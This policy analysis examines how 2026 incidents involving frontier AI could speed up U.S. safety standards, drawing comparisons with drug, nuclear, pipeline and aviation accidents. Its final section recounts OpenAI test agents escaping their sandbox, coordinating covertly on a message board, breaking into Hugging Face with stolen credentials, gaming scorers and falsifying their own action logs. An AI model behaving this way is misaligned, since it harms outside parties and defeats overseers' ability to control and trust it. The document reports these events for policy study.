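# How incidents at frontier AI companies could speed up U.S. safety standards, and the options for new ones

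## What a safety standard is and who can set one in the United States

A safety standard for artificial intelligence (AI) is a stated practice or level of performance for companies that build AI systems. It can cover how to test a model before release, how to isolate it during the test, and whom to tell when something goes wrong. Developers can ignore a voluntary standard without breaking the law, but a mandatory standard is legally binding, usually with a penalty for violations.

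The U.S. debate over such standards centers on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, and on frontier developers, the few companies that train them. It became more urgent in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. (An agent is a program, built on an AI model, that uses software tools to work through a long task without a person approving each step.) Agents being tested at other American companies also got into outside systems. Federal officials, state legislators and the companies themselves have since put forward guidance, pledges and bills. One way to compare these is to ask what each would have required of OpenAI that July, and by what date. The answer depends largely on what kind of document each one is and whether its author has the power to compel compliance.

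### From guidance to law

Guidance is voluntary advice from a public body. On October 27, 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency inside the Commerce Department, published ten principles for managing the identity of AI agents. As Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarizes them, an organization should give every agent its own identity, keep the agent's access minimal and revocable, and log its actions in a record that the agent cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that existing technology does not fully meet all ten. A company that does not follow them faces no penalty and does not have to explain why. NIST's key practices for AI agent incidents, also from October, are voluntary too.

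A voluntary consensus standard is a text that members of a private standards body negotiate until they broadly agree on it, which commonly takes years. The best-known AI example is probably ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in 2023. It describes how an organization should manage its AI systems, and companies can pay an outside auditor to certify that they follow it. NIST contributes to this process but doesn't control it. According to Executive Gov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*, one task group of NIST's AI consortium writes "zero drafts", early texts that go to the private bodies as a starting point.

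Companies can also bind themselves, by a public pledge or by contract. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is a public pledge. The testing agreements that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026 with NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are closer to a contract. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reported that the agreements let government evaluators examine models before and after public release. Developers give this access voluntarily, and they often hand over versions with reduced safeguards so that the evaluators can see what the model is capable of. CAISI announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations by the time the agreements were signed.

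A statute is a law that a legislature passes, such as California's law on frontier developers, which has been in force since January 2026. An agency rule also has the force of law, but an agency can write one only on a subject that a legislature has given it authority over. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim final rule on AI chips (Dille, 2026, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*). An interim final rule can take effect before the agency has answered public comments. Commerce could issue the rule because Congress had given it authority over exports. Congress has given no agency comparable authority over how a developer tests a model on its own premises.

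A White House demand of October 2026 fits none of these categories. Anthropic had told the State Department that one of its models had submitted visa applications through a public web form during testing. The Super Intelligence Force, a new task force that coordinates federal AI policy, responded by demanding that AI companies disclose and remedy security incidents involving their models. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) presented the demand as a mandate, and the force called it a national security obligation. But the force's statement specified no enforcement mechanism or penalty, as *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) pointed out. Unless a statute, rule or contract requires disclosure, a company that doesn't report an incident has arguably broken no law.

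### How a voluntary document becomes binding

Advice can gain legal force unchanged, most directly when a statute cites it. Federal information-security law makes certain NIST standards compulsory for federal agencies. Texas's AI statute, in force since January 2026, takes a softer approach. It gives a company a defense if the company finds its own violation through internal review and substantially complies with NIST's risk-management profile for generative AI or another recognized framework. Because the statute refers to the most recent version of the profile, NIST can change a company's legal position in Texas by revising the profile, even though NIST cannot compel anyone.

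Procurement is the second route. The Pentagon's standard contract terms require suppliers that hold sensitive defense information to follow a NIST security guide, Special Publication 800-171, which is voluntary for everyone else, and to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. An agency could write advice on AI agents into its contracts in the same way. The government is already a customer of frontier developers. Its new portal, America.gov, runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. Since March 2026, NIST's AI center has also worked with the General Services Administration, a central purchasing agency, on how to evaluate AI systems. But a contract binds only the companies that choose to sign it, and a clause about the product being sold would not necessarily cover an experiment on an unreleased model,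 like the one in which the July break-in began.

Courts also decide, in negligence cases, whether the defendant took reasonable care. A judge or jury may consider published guidance and what the rest of the industry does, but neither is decisive. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court found tugboats unseaworthy because they lacked working radios, which would have brought their crews a storm warning, although few tug owners supplied radios at the time. An AI company could therefore lose even if it did what its competitors do, or win even if it ignored a NIST document. Guidance from October 2026 is weak evidence of what a careful company should have known that July, though it would count for more against a company whose agents escaped the following spring. Courts also rule only after the harm has happened, often years later.

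### Who can require what

NIST's center for AI, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is the federal body most closely involved with AI safety standards. NIST's page on the center lists its tasks: developing guidelines, helping industry write voluntary standards, signing voluntary agreements with developers, and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The list includes no power to demand a model, inspect a laboratory, fine a company or delay a release. In July, the center could have asked OpenAI for an account of what happened, but it could not have required one.

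The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, issues directives that bind civilian federal agencies but not private companies. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave CISA 30 days to issue new directives for defending those agencies' systems. The order also has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide, after classified tests of cyber capability, which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers of those models may offer the government early access to them but are not required to. Officials had until August 1 to set up the process, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face before that date.

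The Commerce Department's strongest tool is export control. The department can stop chips from leaving the country, and violations of its export rules can bring heavy penalties, but those rules cover only what crosses a border.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, is the agency best placed to hold companies to their public promises. A company that publicly promises to isolate its models during tests and then does not may have deceived its customers, so the FTC can sometimes give a voluntary pledge legal consequences. It acts mostly after the fact, and its procedure for writing trade rules is slow. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also sits on the Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates the president's AI policy, according to Executive Gov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.

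Only Congress can create a nationwide duty for all frontier developers and choose an agency to enforce it. The FRONTIER Act is one bill that would do so. State legislatures can impose duties on companies that do business in their states, as California, New York and Illinois have done. State attorneys general enforce those statutes along with older consumer-protection laws. States cannot regulate where Congress has validly preempted state law.

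Private auditors and standards bodies have expertise but no authority of their own. An auditor sees only what its client agrees to show. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both promoted outside evaluation firms, but that their companies can limit the evaluators' access or stop using them. Some bills would change this by requiring developers to hire an independent verification organization, a private body the government licenses to judge whether safety measures are adequate.

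### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

CAISSI has had three names in about three years. The Biden administration announced it as the U.S. AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and housed it in NIST. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, which stayed within NIST (NIST, 2025). MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* described the institute's core mission as continuing under another name, with support from both parties, while FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* described a pivot away from "safety". The center got its present name after an executive order of September 29, 2026.

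That order, which Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* printed in full, directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. It does not change statutes or require agencies to alter existing regulations or contracts. The White House said the old term understated what the technology can do, while the Hindustan Times attributed the change to the technology's falling popularity.

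The order gives "superintelligence" the existing statutory definition of AI. Under U.S. Code's *Definitions*, that covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people have set. This includes spam filters, whereas in ordinary use the word means a system far more capable than any human. The president's science adviser had 60 days, until November 28, to propose a new definition for Congress to enact. Until Congress acts, the order changes the name of the federal AI center and the terms used in its publications, but not any developer's legal duties.

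The center's funding and leadership matter because most proposals for federal standards would give it work. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to the Associated Press. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, in July, the same month as the Hugging Face break-in. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported on July 21 that NIST's own director, Arvind Raman, had taken over as acting head. By August, members of Congress were asking why the center had stopped publishing its findings on how safely AI systems performed.

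Control of the center may also be moving to the White House. On October 12, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cited a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move there and answer to Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report there informally. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources. Critics fear that political appointees could soften findings to suit the industry, while others expect the center to gain influence and perhaps money from being closer to the president.

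The law does little to prevent such changes, because the Commerce Department, not Congress, determined the center's form. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Obernolte's office describes a discussion draft that would establish the center by statute and authorize $100 million a year for 2027 through 2029, ten times its present allocation. The center's standards would remain voluntary, but it would also license the private organizations that audit large developers.

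### Preemption, and federal law before the break-in

Any federal statute would have to settle how far it preempts, or overrides, state law. Congress can override all state rules on a subject, including stricter ones, or it can set a minimum and override only weaker state rules. The federal minimum wage takes the second approach, so a state may require employers to pay more than the federal rate but not less.

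Representative Obernolte's draft takes the first form within a limited area. For three years it would displace every state and local law that specifically targets the development of AI models. It would leave in place laws on the use or deployment of AI, laws of general application and the right to sue under common law. The draft's reach would depend heavily on how "development" is interpreted. A state rule on how a company must confine its agents during internal tests, the safeguard that failed at OpenAI, would probably count as a law on development and be displaced.

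A president cannot preempt state law by declaring a policy. President Trump's order of December 2025, Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), called for a single national framework and relied on a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The department has since folded that group's work into a wider Super Intelligence Task Force, whose duties include coordinating the department's own civil suits, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. State laws stay in force unless a court blocks them or Congress preempts them.

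By the start of summer 2026, Congress had passed no general law on the safety of frontier models, only narrower ones, including a 2020 act that coordinates federal AI research and a 2025 act against publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. The closest thing to a federal safety requirement had been President Biden's order of October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial mobilization, to make companies report safety tests on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office. His own order of June 2, 2026 states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license or permit for new models.

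In July, no federal law written for AI required OpenAI to prove that it could contain its agents or to tell CAISI that they had escaped. OpenAI was still subject to California's statute on frontier developers and to the general laws on computer crime, consumer protection and negligence that apply to any company.

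## How accidents led to safety rules in other U.S. industries

In several other U.S. industries, safety rules followed an accident. A poisonous medicine killed more than 100 Americans in 1937, and Congress passed a new drug law within nine months. Congress also passed a law on reporting cyberattacks after one shut down a major fuel pipeline in 2021, but more than five years after that attack, companies still don't have to report anything under the law.

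### Focusing events and policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon introduced the idea of a policy window in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, after interviewing people who worked on federal health and transportation policy. He described three "streams" that run largely independently. The problem stream consists of conditions that officials think the government should do something about. The policy stream consists of proposals, which specialists may have been refining for years. The politics stream consists of elections, lobbying and the public mood. A policy window is a short period in which advocates can join all three, usually by offering an existing proposal as the answer to a problem that politicians suddenly want solved.

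In Kingdon's account, an accident leads to a law only if a workable proposal is ready and the political climate favors it. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) adds that the strongest proposals are technically viable and easy to implement. A steady rise in crime or unemployment can also create an opportunity for a new law.

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" loosely for the push that draws officials' attention to a problem, which could be a disaster, a powerful symbol or a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland, a political scientist at North Carolina State University, narrowed the term. According to *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), he defines a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and relatively rare. It harms a particular area or community, or reveals that it could do so in the future, and policymakers and the public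 learn of it at almost the same time. The definition doesn't require deaths, so the AI break-ins of 2026 could count.

Birkland's prediction is mainly about attention. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), he found that most focusing events change which issues dominate debate in their field. They can also draw in interest groups, which then try to expand the issue or contain it. Whether a law follows depends on who is organized and what they want. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), he wrote that an event can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but does not guarantee change.

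Both accounts are more useful for explaining the past than for forecasting. Birkland called his theory "entirely retrodictive" because nobody can tell how much an event will focus attention until its effects have appeared. He has usually measured those effects over two years. This makes it easy to choose cases with hindsight, studying accidents that led to famous laws and overlooking those that led to nothing, which are mostly forgotten. Three of the four cases below are open to that objection because they are well known partly for the rules that followed. DeLeo and colleagues also cite research that found windows seldom open after a single event and tend to open after repeated experience of the same problem.

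Critics also question what the resulting laws achieve. DeLeo and colleagues warn that a new law doesn't prove that anyone has learned from the disaster, since many such laws just send more money to existing programs. Birkland initially thought that an event shows people what the "real" problem is, but he now argues that a large event becomes a symbol, which each side interprets to suit its existing goals. The legal scholar Roberta Romano argued in 2005 that Congress rushed to respond to the Enron scandal and put corporate-governance mandates into the Sarbanes-Oxley Act even though the available research gave little reason to expect them to work.

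### The Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths of 1937

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, as a liquid, so its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent. The company checked the mixture's flavor and appearance but did not test its safety, and no law required it to do so. Reports of deaths in Tulsa reached the American Medical Association on October 11. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) heard about them three days later and sent most of its field staff to find the remaining bottles. More than 100 people died, many of them children.

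The FDA could seize the bottles only because of their label. The drug law of 1906 covered adulterated and mislabeled medicines but didn't ban dangerous ones. The word "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol, but it contained none. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no legal ground to seize it.

A bill to replace the 1906 law had been before Congress since June 1933. It stalled largely because the House and Senate disagreed about which agency should regulate drug advertising. The deaths made delay hard to defend, and in March 1938 Congress passed a separate act that gave that authority to the Federal Trade Commission. President Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on June 25, 1938, 257 days after the first reports of deaths.

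Kingdon's account fits this case well, because the bill that had been waiting since 1933 gave Congress something to pass quickly. But the clause that dealt most directly with the deaths was not in that bill, and Congress added it after the elixir. It required a manufacturer to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it, and the manufacturer could go ahead if the FDA did not object, normally within 60 days. The clause took effect the day Roosevelt signed the act, while most of the other provisions had to wait a year. The hurried clause let a drug reach the market simply because the agency had not acted in time. Congress fixed this in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, by requiring the FDA's approval.

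### Three Mile Island and the industry's own inspector

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped, operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. Little radiation got out, and most later studies found no clear effect on nearby residents' health. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant of similar design, and the operators there had recovered in time. No effective warning about that near miss reached the operators in Pennsylvania.

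When the Three Mile Island accident happened on March 28, 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) already licensed every commercial reactor, and it had inspectors at the plant the same day. By May 7, 40 days later, it had begun issuing orders that kept other reactors of the same design shut until their owners made changes. It also stopped granting operating licenses for nearly a year. Congress did less and took longer, addressing emergency planning around reactors in an act of June 30, 1980, that mainly authorized the NRC's budget. The NRC's new rule on emergency plans took effect that November and drew on a report that the NRC and the Environmental Protection Agency had published in December 1978, before the accident.

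Birkland's *After Disaster* contrasts Three Mile Island with the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill. The spill did highly visible damage and ended a 14-year deadlock over oil-spill legislation. Three Mile Island led to less concrete results because its effects were intangible and nuclear politics was already polarized. That is a reasonable description of Congress's response, but the largest change after Three Mile Island came from the nuclear industry.

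In December 1979, about eight months after the Three Mile Island accident, the utilities that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). A presidential commission had urged the industry that October to set and police its own standards of excellence. The utilities also had a strong motive to act because they expected tougher federal controls and feared that another accident at any plant would turn the public against all of them. The political scientist Joseph Rees referred to this shared risk in the title of his 1994 study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*.

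INPO sends teams to inspect plants, typically about every two years. The teams include experienced staff on loan from other utilities, who watch the operators at work and compare what they see with INPO's standards. INPO then grades the plant and discusses the results with the utility's chief executive. It has also told chief executives how their plants compare with others, so a poor grade is embarrassing. The industry's mutual insurer requires members to belong to INPO and considers their grades when setting premiums. INPO also collects reports of equipment failures and near misses and sends the lessons to every plant, a service the operators at Three Mile Island did not have.

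Reactors had far fewer unplanned shutdowns over the next two decades. It is hard to say how much of this was due to INPO, because the NRC tightened its own rules over the same period. Peer pressure also had limits. INPO criticized the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting much change. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty, and INPO's criticism then helped push out the utility's top executives. INPO keeps its plant evaluations confidential, which encourages candor but prevents the public from checking them.

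An INPO for AI would start with fewer advantages. Most utilities in 1979 had regional monopolies, so they lost little by sharing what went wrong. Frontier developers compete for the same customers, and a detailed account of how an agent escaped could show rivals how a developer trains or tests its models. INPO also had the backing of a federal regulator that could close a plant, while frontier developers have no such regulator.

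### The Colonial Pipeline attack and the wait for CIRCIA

On May 7, 2021, Colonial Pipeline found ransomware on its business computers and shut down its pipeline, which carried almost half of the East Coast's fuel. Drivers across the Southeast emptied filling stations before the pipeline restarted five days later. The company paid the attackers about $4.4 million. On May 9, the Transportation Department relaxed limits on working hours for truckers carrying fuel.

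The first new safety duty came from the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which Congress had put in charge of transport security after September 11. The TSA had relied on voluntary guidelines for pipelines, but its founding statute lets it issue emergency security directives without first asking for public comment. Its first pipeline directive took effect 21 days after the Colonial Pipeline attack. It required operators of critical pipelines to report cyber incidents to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, within 12 hours and to name a coordinator whom officials could reach at any time. A second directive in July 2021 required specific technical measures. Pipeline companies complained that some of these suited office computers better than the equipment that controls a pipeline. A year later, the TSA rewrote the directive to set security outcomes and let the companies choose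 how to meet them.

Congress wanted to require incident reporting beyond pipelines. A commission it had set up recommended a national reporting law in March 2020, over a year before the Colonial Pipeline attack. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* links the eventual law to the Colonial attack and to SolarWinds, an espionage campaign that came to light in December 2020, and also mentions fears of cyberattacks connected with Russia's invasion of Ukraine. President Biden signed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) on March 15, 2022, 312 days after Colonial found the ransomware and less than three weeks after the invasion began. The law looks more like a response to accumulated experience than to a single accident.

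CIRCIA requires companies to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24. But it left CISA to define which companies and incidents are covered, and the duties don't apply until CISA's rule takes effect. Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026) reports that CISA published a proposed rule in April 2024, missed the statutory deadline of October 2025 and then aimed for May 2026. CISA had planned public meetings for that March and April but postponed them to June because its parent department's funding had lapsed. Many of the comments it received asked for a narrower scope and lighter burdens, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Eyes September Date for Final Cyber Incident Reporting Rule*. A security executive quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*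 (2026) estimated that the proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organizations.

CISA missed its September target too and sent the final rule to the White House for review on October 1, 2026. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reported that the review was still under way as of November 11, more than 2,000 days after the pipeline attack. The rule's final text and effective date are unknown, but National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) predicts that it will take effect in early 2027.

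CIRCIA therefore required nothing of OpenAI in July 2026. Even a finished rule might not have applied to OpenAI, because the law requires the victims of attacks to report them. National Law Review says the duty falls on a company that "experiences" a covered incident. If the rule had covered Hugging Face, that company would have had 72 hours to report the break-in. OpenAI, whose agents broke in, would arguably have had to report only if the event also seriously compromised its own systems.

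### The 2025 midair collision near Washington

On January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. Federal rules already required aircraft in busy airspace to carry ADS-B Out, which broadcasts their position, but the helicopter had its system off. The rules did not require ADS-B In, which shows pilots the aircraft around them. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, ran simulations of the flight. *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* (Ryan, 2026) reported that ADS-B In could have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision.

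The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) restricted helicopter flights near the airport within two days. It took until March 2026 to make a wider rule, which stopped controllers near major airports from relying mainly on pilots' eyesight to keep helicopters and airplanes apart, according to Reuters' *House Panels to Consider Sweeping Aviation Safety Reforms* (2026). It still hasn't required ADS-B In, which the NTSB has recommended since 2008, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* (2026). Shepardson's *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation* (2026) reports that the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, has said the agency could go ahead on ADS-B without Congress but would prefer direction from lawmakers.

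Almost everyone in Congress supported a new law, but the two chambers wanted different ones. In December 2025, the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which would have required aircraft operators to install the locator equipment by the end of 2031. House committee leaders preferred their own, broader ALERT Act, which responded to all 50 of the NTSB's recommendations from January 2026. According to a source quoted in Roll Call's *Panels unveil aviation safety text as House sets vote on Senate bill* (2026), the House sponsors worried that passing the Senate bill first would slow theirs down. The victims' families urged the House to pass the Senate bill anyway and deal with the other recommendations later.

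The Pentagon endorsed the ROTOR Act in December but withdrew its support days before the House voted in February, citing costs and security risks. The bill fell one vote short of the two-thirds majority required under the fast-track procedure that House leaders had used. In April the House passed the ALERT Act 396 to 10. The NTSB had said that an earlier version fell short of its recommendations, but it supported the amended one. According to CBS News' *House passes aviation safety bill in response to deadly midair collision*, the families objected that some of the technology the bill relied on was not ready for the market, so operators would ask for waivers and Congress would be pressured to extend the deadlines.

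The two bills were still unreconciled when Congress left for its August recess. In October, the Army's own investigation found failures at every level of the system for keeping aircraft apart. The findings put new pressure on the negotiators, according to Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026). On November 17, 657 days after the collision, Senators Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell announced an agreement in principle to require ADS-B In on civilian aircraft. Cruz said he expected Congress to pass the bill by the end of the year, according to AP's *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* (2026). But the agreement left out military aircraft, and AVweb's *Army Delays Resumption of Helicopter Flights Near DCA* reported in early December that lawmakers had still not settled the requirements for them. If they don't finish before the new Congress convenes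 in January 2027, both bills lapse.

### Why some responses were faster

The table counts days from each accident or, for the elixir, from October 11, 1937, when the American Medical Association received the first reports of deaths. "Duty in force" means the first new binding requirement on companies, followed by the broader one where relevant.

| Case | Harm | Proposal already drafted | First official response | New law | Duty in force |
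|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, October 1937 | More than 100 deaths | Drug bill before Congress since 1933, without a safety check before sale | 3 days: FDA starts investigating | 257 days | 257 days: safety evidence before sale |
| Three Mile Island, March 28, 1979 | Partial meltdown, no clear health effects | 1978 report on emergency planning | Same day: NRC inspectors at the plant | 460 days | 40 days: NRC orders to similar plants; 586 days: emergency-planning rule. INPO, a voluntary body, founded after about 250 days |
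| Colonial Pipeline, May 7, 2021 | Pipeline shut for five days, fuel shortages | 2020 recommendation for a national reporting law | 2 days: relief for fuel truckers | 312 days | 21 days: TSA directive, pipelines only; CIRCIA duties not in force after more than 2,000 days |
| Midair collision, January 29, 2025 | 67 deaths | ADS-B In recommended since 2008, no bill pending | 2 days: FAA restricts helicopters | None after more than 670 days | 2 days: local helicopter limits; no ADS-B In duty yet |

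Four cases can't prove a general rule, but the clearest pattern is that agencies with existing authority acted fastest. The NRC, the TSA and the FAA all imposed binding requirements within six weeks. In 1937, the FDA could only pursue a mislabeled product, and companies had no real safety duty until Congress created one. The number of deaths explains the speed of the response much less well. The Colonial attack killed no one but led to a binding directive in three weeks, while the aviation accident killed 67 people and has not yet led to a law.

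However, an agency with the authority to act may not use it. The TSA oversaw pipeline security for almost two decades before it set any mandatory requirements, and the FAA has left the ADS-B In recommendation unadopted since 2008. The quick measures were also narrow, covering one reactor design, one kind of infrastructure and the airspace around one airport.

A drafted bill saves time once the House and Senate are willing to settle their differences. The drug bill had been pending for more than four years when the elixir reached pharmacies, and the deaths helped end the dispute that was holding it up. There was no such bill after the midair collision. The Senate took almost 11 months to pass one, and the House then wrote a competing bill. Both chambers voted almost unanimously, but each still defended its own text. Rival AI bills with broad support could stall in the same way.

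The nuclear industry acted faster than Congress because it feared harsher government action, which was a credible threat because the NRC was already shutting reactors down. Companies that don't expect a regulator to act have less reason to let their competitors inspect them.

Congress passed both the drug law and CIRCIA within a year of the accidents that led to them. The drug law put its safety duty in the statute, so it bound manufacturers from the day of signing. CIRCIA's duty depends on a rule that CISA still hadn't finished more than four and a half years after the law passed. Since no agency has the TSA's kind of authority over AI developers, Congress would probably have to write a duty for them into the statute itself for it to take effect quickly. A bill that leaves an agency to define the incidents and companies later could pass within months of a break-in and still require nothing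 of developers for years.

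## The 2026 incidents and how they became known

OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from July 11 to July 13, 2026, and another week passed before either company knew whose agents they were. In the following months, Anthropic, Meta and Google each confirmed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests. Almost everything the public knows about these events comes from the companies, from reporters citing unnamed sources, or from researchers to whom a company chose to give access.

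### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find flaws in software and use them to break in. OpenAI ran it on its own computers with some safeguards switched off to find out the most its models could do. Two models took part, according to the technical report OpenAI published on August 26. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells with more safeguards. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never planned to release. OpenAI intended the test to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

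The trouble had started two months earlier, on May 8, when an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that it could not finish without internet access and tried to get around the block. Within days, other agents were leaving notes for one another in a shared service that OpenAI had provided for downloading software. By May 26 some had reached the internet through it, and around then an OpenAI team noticed both the notes and the forbidden connections. In late June, agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator control of the shared service. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On July 4 the agents' traffic crashed the service. Responders then discovered the takeover, closed the weaknesses they had found, and let cyber tests resume on July 7.

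Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI said the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how much the agents had been communicating. The takeover resembles the stuck valve at Davis-Besse, a near miss whose lesson never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. Here, though, the warning only had to be passed between teams in one company.

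From July 8, agents in the restarted tests were exchanging messages again and reaching the internet. On July 10 one of them found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents. The next day, agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

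*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructed how the agents worked together. Two of the three authors work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 found an improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents on the board had impossible tasks because nobody could exploit the flaw they had to use, so they looked for ways to fool the automated scorer instead. One agent became a coordinator and gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts the researchers evaluated contained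 small falsifications.

Accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI and Hugging Face both concluded in July that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers and attacked mainly to learn how the scorer checked answers. The agents' written reasoning shows that they knew the attack was outside their assigned tasks and took part anyway.

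The break-in did real but limited damage to Hugging Face. The agents ran code on 41 of its production servers, copied four private code repositories, and took credentials for its private network, cloud accounts and messaging system. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes at length from Hugging Face's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. The reconstruction begins two days before OpenAI's date for the break-in because it includes the agents' preparations on another company's machines. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected with cyber tests. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the public models and datasets that other developers download, but it still had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists.

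### How OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and made it public on July 16. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system, but the company could not identify the model behind it. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement. It had also tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards could not distinguish a victim's investigators from an attacker and blocked the requests. It then switched to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

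OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer, to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about a group of agents attacking OpenAI's own research systems. On July 20, while investigating that alert, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that its intruder had taken some of the same credentials. OpenAI announced the connection on July 21.

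In that announcement, OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face with stopping the activity on its servers and said that OpenAI's security team had discovered the activity internally. But according to the August timeline, OpenAI's alert came six days after the break-in ended and three days after Hugging Face published its own account. If the agents had not also attacked OpenAI, or if Hugging Face had kept quiet, the connection might have taken much longer to find. OpenAI later reported that the agents had also used four accounts on four other online services during the incident.

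OpenAI's technical report and the METR and Redwood study both came out on August 26. The study's three researchers had spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits, with access to more than a thousand full transcripts. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI decided which dates they could examine and could remove any non-public information from their text. The researchers said OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

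However, the terms excluded the events of May and OpenAI's own investigation, and the researchers did not see OpenAI's report before publication. Their study therefore cannot confirm OpenAI's account of the early warnings. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI and its lawyers. Wijk and colleagues also acknowledged that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

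### What other companies found

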